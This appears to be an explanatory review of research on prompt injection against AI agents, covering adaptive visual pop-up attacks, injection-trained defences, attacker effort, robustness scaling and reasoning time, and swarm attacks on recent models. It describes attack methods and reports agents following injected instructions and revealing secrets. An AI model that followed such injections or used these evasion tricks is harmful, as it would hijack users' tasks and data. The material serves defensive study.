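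Some agents use websites by looking at screenshots and clicking, so an attacker can mislead them with what appears on the screen. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this form of prompt injection in November. Earlier tests mostly used pop-ups that openly stated the malicious task, but this one used ordinary-looking requests to sign in, prove that the visitor is human or allow notifications. The buttons had harmful destinations that were in the page's code but not visible on the screen.

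The test pages combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three kinds of harm: downloading a malicious file, typing login details into a false page, and granting a permission. This gave 180 pages for agents that see only screenshots and another 180 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. All the pages were local copies, so no real user was at risk. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action before the defence raised an alarm.

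The adaptive attacker was a language model that knew how the defence worked but had no access to its parameters. It could change the wording and appearance of the pop-up, and it had at most ten attempts per page, including the original version. The table shows the share of runs in which the attack succeeded against the defences that had some effect on the original pages.

| Defence | Agent | Original pages | Adapted pages |
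|---|---|---|---|
| None | Screenshots only | 92.0% | not tested |
| SnapGuard | Screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-context examples | Screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | Screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| None | Screenshots and list | 89.3% | not tested |
| SnapGuard | Screenshots and list | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | Screenshots and list | 70.4% | 74.1% |

SnapGuard looks for screenshots with unusual visual patterns, so a redesigned page could get past it. DeAction checks whether each action serves the user's task. In one setting, it was harder to evade but also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

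The adaptive attack succeeded in about 92% of runs for both kinds of agent, averaged over all the defences. The original pages already succeeded in about 80% on average, so adaptation explains only part of that figure. Most of the defences had almost no effect on either version of the attack. A detector can't determine where a button leads from a screenshot alone, and clicking appears reasonable when the agent must sign in to continue. Checking where the button leads before the agent clicks it would address the problem more directly than looking for suspicious wording.

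The agent in these tests was a small model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers then tried only the adapted pages that had worked on this model against two other models, and those pages worked unchanged in 84% to 95% of runs.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a detector on their attack pages. Its failure rate on the original pages fell from around 90% to zero, but it raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77% for the other. It had probably learned to flag pop-ups in general. The researchers do not report testing the retrained detector against an attacker who adapts to it.

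### Training agents on injected prompts

Developers also harden agents by attacking them with an automated tool, collecting the injections that work, and training the agents to resist them. But *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, an article by Zorz (2026), reported in November that agents trained on a larger collection of injections were easier to hijack in three of four tests.

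*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, with a new one, also called PIPETTE. The researchers trained two small models on each tool's successful attacks, either by reinforcement learning or by having the model copy what it does when the attack is absent. The percentages below are the share of 40 tasks that the most successful of three unseen attacks hijacked after training.

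| Model and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

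The evidence that training on more attacks can make an agent weaker is limited. In three of the four comparisons between RL-Hammer and PISmith, the difference is one or two tasks out of 40. In the fourth it is 19 tasks against 11, and even that could be partly chance. Both agents were trained, so the comparisons don't show that training made either one worse than an untrained agent. The largest collection of attacks, PIPETTE's, produced the most robust agent every time.

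He and colleagues think the variety of attacks matters more than their number. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by repeating the trick in new words. RL-Hammer and PISmith both try to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, which a tool can produce by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) built *PISmith* to expose weak defences, and repetition is less of a problem for that purpose than for training.

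PIPETTE rewards new techniques instead. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and a program reduces these descriptions to a short list of basic techniques. A new attack then earns an extra reward of

s · (1 − E)

where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, and E is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the known techniques explain it. A reworded old trick with an E of 0.9 earns 0.1, while a new one with an E of 0.2 earns 0.8. The program updates the list regularly, so a trick stops paying once it is familiar. The score depends on another language model's judgement, and PIPETTE's collection was also larger than the others, so the experiment doesn't prove that variety alone made the difference.

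The complete system adds a training method that rewards the agent both for finishing the user's task and for resisting the attack. On three models trained this way, attackers who had up to about 250 tries to rewrite their injections hijacked between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks. Before training, the most successful attack on one of these models, GPT-OSS-20B, had hijacked 92.5%. The trained models did ordinary tasks about as well as before.

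These results are promising, but the attackers were weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues. He and colleagues point out that "adaptive" can mean that an attacker knows how the defence works or that he refines his attack through repeated attempts. Their attackers only refined their attacks, using a model with 4 billion parameters to write them, and had no information about PIPETTE. A similar search hijacked only 12.5% of tasks on a small version of MetaSecAlign, the defence whose larger version failed in 96% of cases when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacks. The small version's limited ability explains part of that gap, because the search hijacked only 17.5% of tasks even on the same model without the defence. Outsiders still need to test PIPETTE with a stronger attacker who knows the method.

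### How hard will attackers try?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much computation that takes. Cryptographers make a similar assumption, but they can rely on problems that no existing computer could solve. A defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors has no comparable protection.

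People who build defences can reply that most real attackers don't try this hard. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are easy to install and stop some unskilled or opportunistic attackers. Most of the injections that Google and Forcepoint found on the web were of that kind. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which proposes a training method for agents, also objects to tests that let the attacker change anything in the agent's surroundings. A criminal can send an email or edit his own website, but usually can't rewrite the user's calendar. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that disagreements about whether a defence works often come from assuming different threat models.

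Many of these attacks took little effort, which weakens the objection about effort. Half of the successful searches against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 13 queries or fewer, and with PIGuard the median was 46. But each query provided more information than a criminal would normally get. It revealed the agent's actions and, when a filter was in place, the filter's confidence level. Attackers who email a stranger's assistant may see nothing. They could practise on their own accounts with the same product, as the ransomware group could with its own copy of the email filter, but they wouldn't know which documents or extra protections the victim has.

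A defence that fails Nasr and colleagues' test can still be worth having. In one contest scenario, MELON cut the success rate of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode from 11.1% to 0.4%. If tries were independent, five would give an attacker a 44% chance of success without MELON and a 2% chance with it. After 500 tries against MELON, the chance would be 87%, so the defence helps a lot only if the operator can stop the attacker after a few tries. GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, however, did slightly worse with MELON than without it.

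Models can also become harder for ordinary attackers to break while remaining vulnerable to determined ones. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but think the average case has improved much more than the worst case. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern at Google DeepMind in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and by autumn 2026 attacks from a large public contest rarely worked on the newest ones. The researchers then built a stronger attacker, a group of agents that work in teams, share notes and look at one another's best attempts. It could make even the most robust models tested follow injected instructions, and every model became less resistant as the attacking agents became more capable.

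The attacks in their test had harmless goals, such as recording a health measurement when the user had asked to book a tutor. This separates a model's ability to ignore injected instructions from its reluctance to do damage, but such attacks may also be easier than theft or sabotage. Kurakin and colleagues argue that harmless steps can still add up to an attack. Ransomware, for example, lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals, which are all routine tasks. The researchers also switched off the protections that Google puts around Gemini, so their results don't show how often the attacks would work on Google's products.

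## Do larger and more capable models resist attack better?

The attacking agents that Kurakin and colleagues built became more effective when they ran on better models. Developers hope the same progress will help their own models resist attack. A model that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer for an attacker to find, and one that uses context better should distinguish an instruction in a stranger's email from one given by its user. But general ability doesn't guarantee robustness, as the superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurs show. Attackers can also buy more computing power, so the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more.

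### Larger image classifiers

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much scale helps adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million artificial pictures. They then fitted the loss under attack to a formula:

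L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither reduces E. The researchers let B and E vary with the quality of the artificial pictures, because more realistic pictures gave better results for the same amount of computation.

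The formula also shows how to divide a computing budget. With a hundred times as much computation, a developer should use about nine times as many parameters and eleven times as many pictures. By this standard, a leading 2023 model with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69% was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to reach 71.59% with only 79 million parameters and more pictures. With a larger budget, they reached the 73.71% that still led the leaderboard in 2026.

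However, the fitted trend rises slowly and levels off near 90%, even with perfectly realistic training pictures. The researchers estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. Their best model took a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extends the trend almost nine powers of ten beyond the experiments. A better training method could also change it. Still, the estimate is a good reason not to expect much from scaling up the current method alone.

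To find out why the trend levels off below 100%, the researchers examined the 2,629 test pictures on which attacks had fooled their best model. Three of them and GPT-4 tried to name what each picture showed. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. If people could name all the attacked pictures that did not fool the model, their accuracy on the whole test set would be about 90%, close to the ceiling in the formula.

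The researchers classed a picture as invalid if at most one of its four raters gave the original label and none gave it confidently. Of the 727 invalid pictures, 39% led most raters to make the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, which still leaves the network well behind. The attacks were designed to fool the network, and people might do worse against attacks designed to fool them.

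Scale has helped more on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* describes a model with about a billion parameters, trained on about 5 billion examples. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) report that this model has a robust accuracy of 71% at a limit of 4/255, compared with about 60% for the best models on the leaderboard. That is a large improvement, but the model still fails on 29% of pictures under attack.

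### Who gains from more computation?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, most of them at FAR.AI, compared attackers and defenders directly. They turned language models into classifiers, for example to detect spam, so that they could check automatically whether an attack had worked. The models came from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, and the largest had 14 billion parameters. The main attack was GCG, the gradient method described earlier.

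Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, one Pythia model was easier to fool than another with a fiftieth as many parameters.

Adversarial training worked much more reliably. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacks to a pool, whether or not they had succeeded, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round required so much more computation that they used more overall.

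The researchers then calculated how much computation an attacker needed to fool the spam detector on 2% of the messages it had classified correctly. They plotted this against the computation spent on adversarial training. For a model of a given size, the results roughly follow

attack computation ∝ (training computation)^s

with s below 1. If s were 0.8, for example, a defender who doubled the training would force the attacker to spend only 1.74 times as much. The attacker gains ground at every model size they studied.

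But the whole curve shifts in the defender's favour as models grow. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. The slope also doesn't reflect the defender's advantage of training the model only once, whereas these attackers had to search again for every message.

The forecast depends on the attacker using a method similar to the one in training. After training on attack strings at the end of a message, larger models were better than smaller ones at resisting strings inserted slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. Howe and colleagues also tested mainly classifiers, and an assistant that can use tools gives an attacker many more ways to succeed.

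### More time to reason

A developer can also use more computation each time a model answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and the developer can make them reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning made two such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They gave the models no extra training against the attacks.

In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. An attacker used that text to try to make the model answer "42". The attack succeeded more often when the text was longer, but for any fixed length, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also stopped most attacks in which web pages contained instructions to output a particular word.

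Longer reasoning did not help when the attacker could rewrite a harmful request. The attacker was another language model, which had up to 25 attempts at each request and used the target's replies to improve the next one. It usually succeeded within a few attempts. It sometimes removed any sign of bad intent, for example by asking for an educational comparison of privacy tools. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these results mainly to unclear rules, since answering the rewritten request might be acceptable. That is a fair objection to the scoring, but a real attacker would still have the information they wanted.

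Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its rules, without knowing how long it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning-time settings, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest.

Reasoning also gives attackers new targets. Some prompts caused o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to attack. In other cases the model got stuck in unproductive reasoning. At every reasoning setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of answers with the most reasoning than on typical answers.

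Later work found similar benefits and limits in other models. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models against fixed sets of attacks. One of them, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of injected instructions with a budget of 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Longer reasoning also helped models avoid revealing secrets contained in their instructions, but made little difference to how often they refused harmful requests.

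These benefits depend on hiding the reasoning. Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning text instead of the final answer and found that longer reasoning contained more of what attackers wanted, including secrets. Kurakin and colleagues found that visible reasoning also helps attackers improve their next attempt. Attacking agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, a larger Google model, in 8% of scenarios when they could read its reasoning and in none when they couldn't.

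Longer reasoning gives less protection against attacks on images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, point out that attacked images fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and still 39% at the longest reasoning setting that OpenAI reported. McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning can't protect a model that has already misread the image. To test this, they told three models to ignore the text in an image, then used gradients to strengthen that text's influence. The instruction made a heavily hardened model much more resistant, but the attack still succeeded against an undefended one. They also found that InternVL, a reasoning model, gained little from longer reasoning until they hardened the part that processes images. They conclude that reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust.

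### The newest models under attack

By late 2026, attacks from the public prompt-injection contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which Kurakin and colleagues cite. Nobody had adapted the attacks to the models tested.

Attackers who adapt succeed far more often. Kurakin and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, let 16 agents attack each model in 100 scenarios. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which they made the model carry out an unrelated action. The first four columns show results with a limit of 150 queries per scenario, and the last shows results with a limit of 320. Google's additional safeguards were off.

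| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks | Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
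| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% | 99% |

Every model in the table did worst against Argon. When each Gemini model faced an attacker running on the same model, the attacker's success rate within 150 queries fell from 83% for the first model to 18%, 27% and 13% for the next three. Google's defences therefore improved more than its models' skill at attacking, at least with that number of queries.

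General ability doesn't explain this improvement, since Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are among the most capable open models and still failed in almost every scenario. Training specifically against attacks is a more likely explanation. *SecPO* (2026) reports that adversarial training cut successful injections against Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, to about a tenth. The remaining attacks could be hard to notice, because on one benchmark the agent also finished the user's task in 75 of the 140 cases where the attack succeeded.

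In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that read web pages. The team came from two universities and Perplexity, which makes a browser agent. They started with malicious instructions, most of them from real websites, and used the agent's responses to rewrite each one up to 63 times. The table shows the percentage of 1,024 tasks on which the attack succeeded.

| Agent | Original text | Within 64 attempts | Attacks on the answer | Attacks that change something |
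|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 93% | 97% | 84% |

The last two columns divide the adapted attacks by goal. Some only had to alter the agent's answer, while others had to change files, messages or other data. The second kind is more dangerous, but it worked less often against every agent.

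A model that can recognise an attack doesn't necessarily resist it. Chen and colleagues showed models a page and asked whether it contained an injection. The models flagged 74% of the injections that they had followed in a separate test, where they were working on a user's task.

There is less evidence about models with their normal safeguards on. Kurakin and colleagues ran one small test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's protections. A weaker attacker, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. These attacks had openly harmful goals, so the result can't be compared with the table of Gemini models. Deep and colleagues tried to extract their three secrets from models with only the default safety settings on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three within 100 adaptive attacks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so within 3,000. Each model attacked itself, so more capable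 models also faced more capable attackers.

### What a 1% success rate means

By the retry formula, an attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. But the same 1% average could also arise if the assistants of one user in 100 always follow the attacker's instruction and the rest never do. In that case, sending every user the same message 100 times would still succeed against only 1% of them.

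Chen and colleagues' results show that the formula can be far off in either direction. The original text worked on 2.05% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 64 attempts would succeed on 73% of tasks, but the actual figure was 31%. For GPT-5.5, the formula predicts 27%, but the actual figure was 65%. An operator who relied on the first column of the table would also have chosen the wrong model, GPT-5.5, which resisted the original text better but the adapted attacks much worse.

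Some tasks are easier to attack than others. Chen and colleagues tested seven agents and found 284 tasks on which the attack succeeded against all of them. These were about nine in ten of the tasks on which it succeeded against Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent. An attacker who succeeds against Sonnet 5 on a task can therefore expect the other agents to be vulnerable on it too.

Attackers also learn between attempts. In the tests by Deep and colleagues, the score often stayed near zero for dozens or hundreds of rounds, then jumped to almost full disclosure in a single round. An average over the early rounds would not have predicted the jump. What attackers learn can also help them against new targets. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, agents running on Argon started without any known tricks and broke 65% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 queries. When the agents could save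 each successful trick and reuse it in later scenarios, they broke 95%.

Attackers don't always benefit from learning from failed attempts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an early experiment in which an attacker had ten turns to improve a jailbreak but did no better than ten independent repetitions of its first turn would have done. The benefit depends on how much an attacker can learn from a failure and whether it can use what it learns.

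### Measuring the cost of breaking each generation

The most useful measurement would be how much computation and expert time an attacker needs to break each successive generation of models. An independent tester could fix a set of tasks and measure what it takes to succeed on half of them. The tester would keep each new model's normal safeguards on and use the best attacker available at its release. The attacker would know how the defence works and could reuse what they learned on earlier targets.

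The tester would also keep the older attackers and run them against each new model. If only the older attackers need more resources to succeed, defenders are keeping up, but they are gaining if the resources needed by the newest attackers also rise over several generations, and rise faster than those attackers' budgets. Developers would need to supply versions of each model with and without training against attacks so that the tester could find out whether general ability is responsible. If the versions without that training also became harder to break, robustness would be increasing with general ability.
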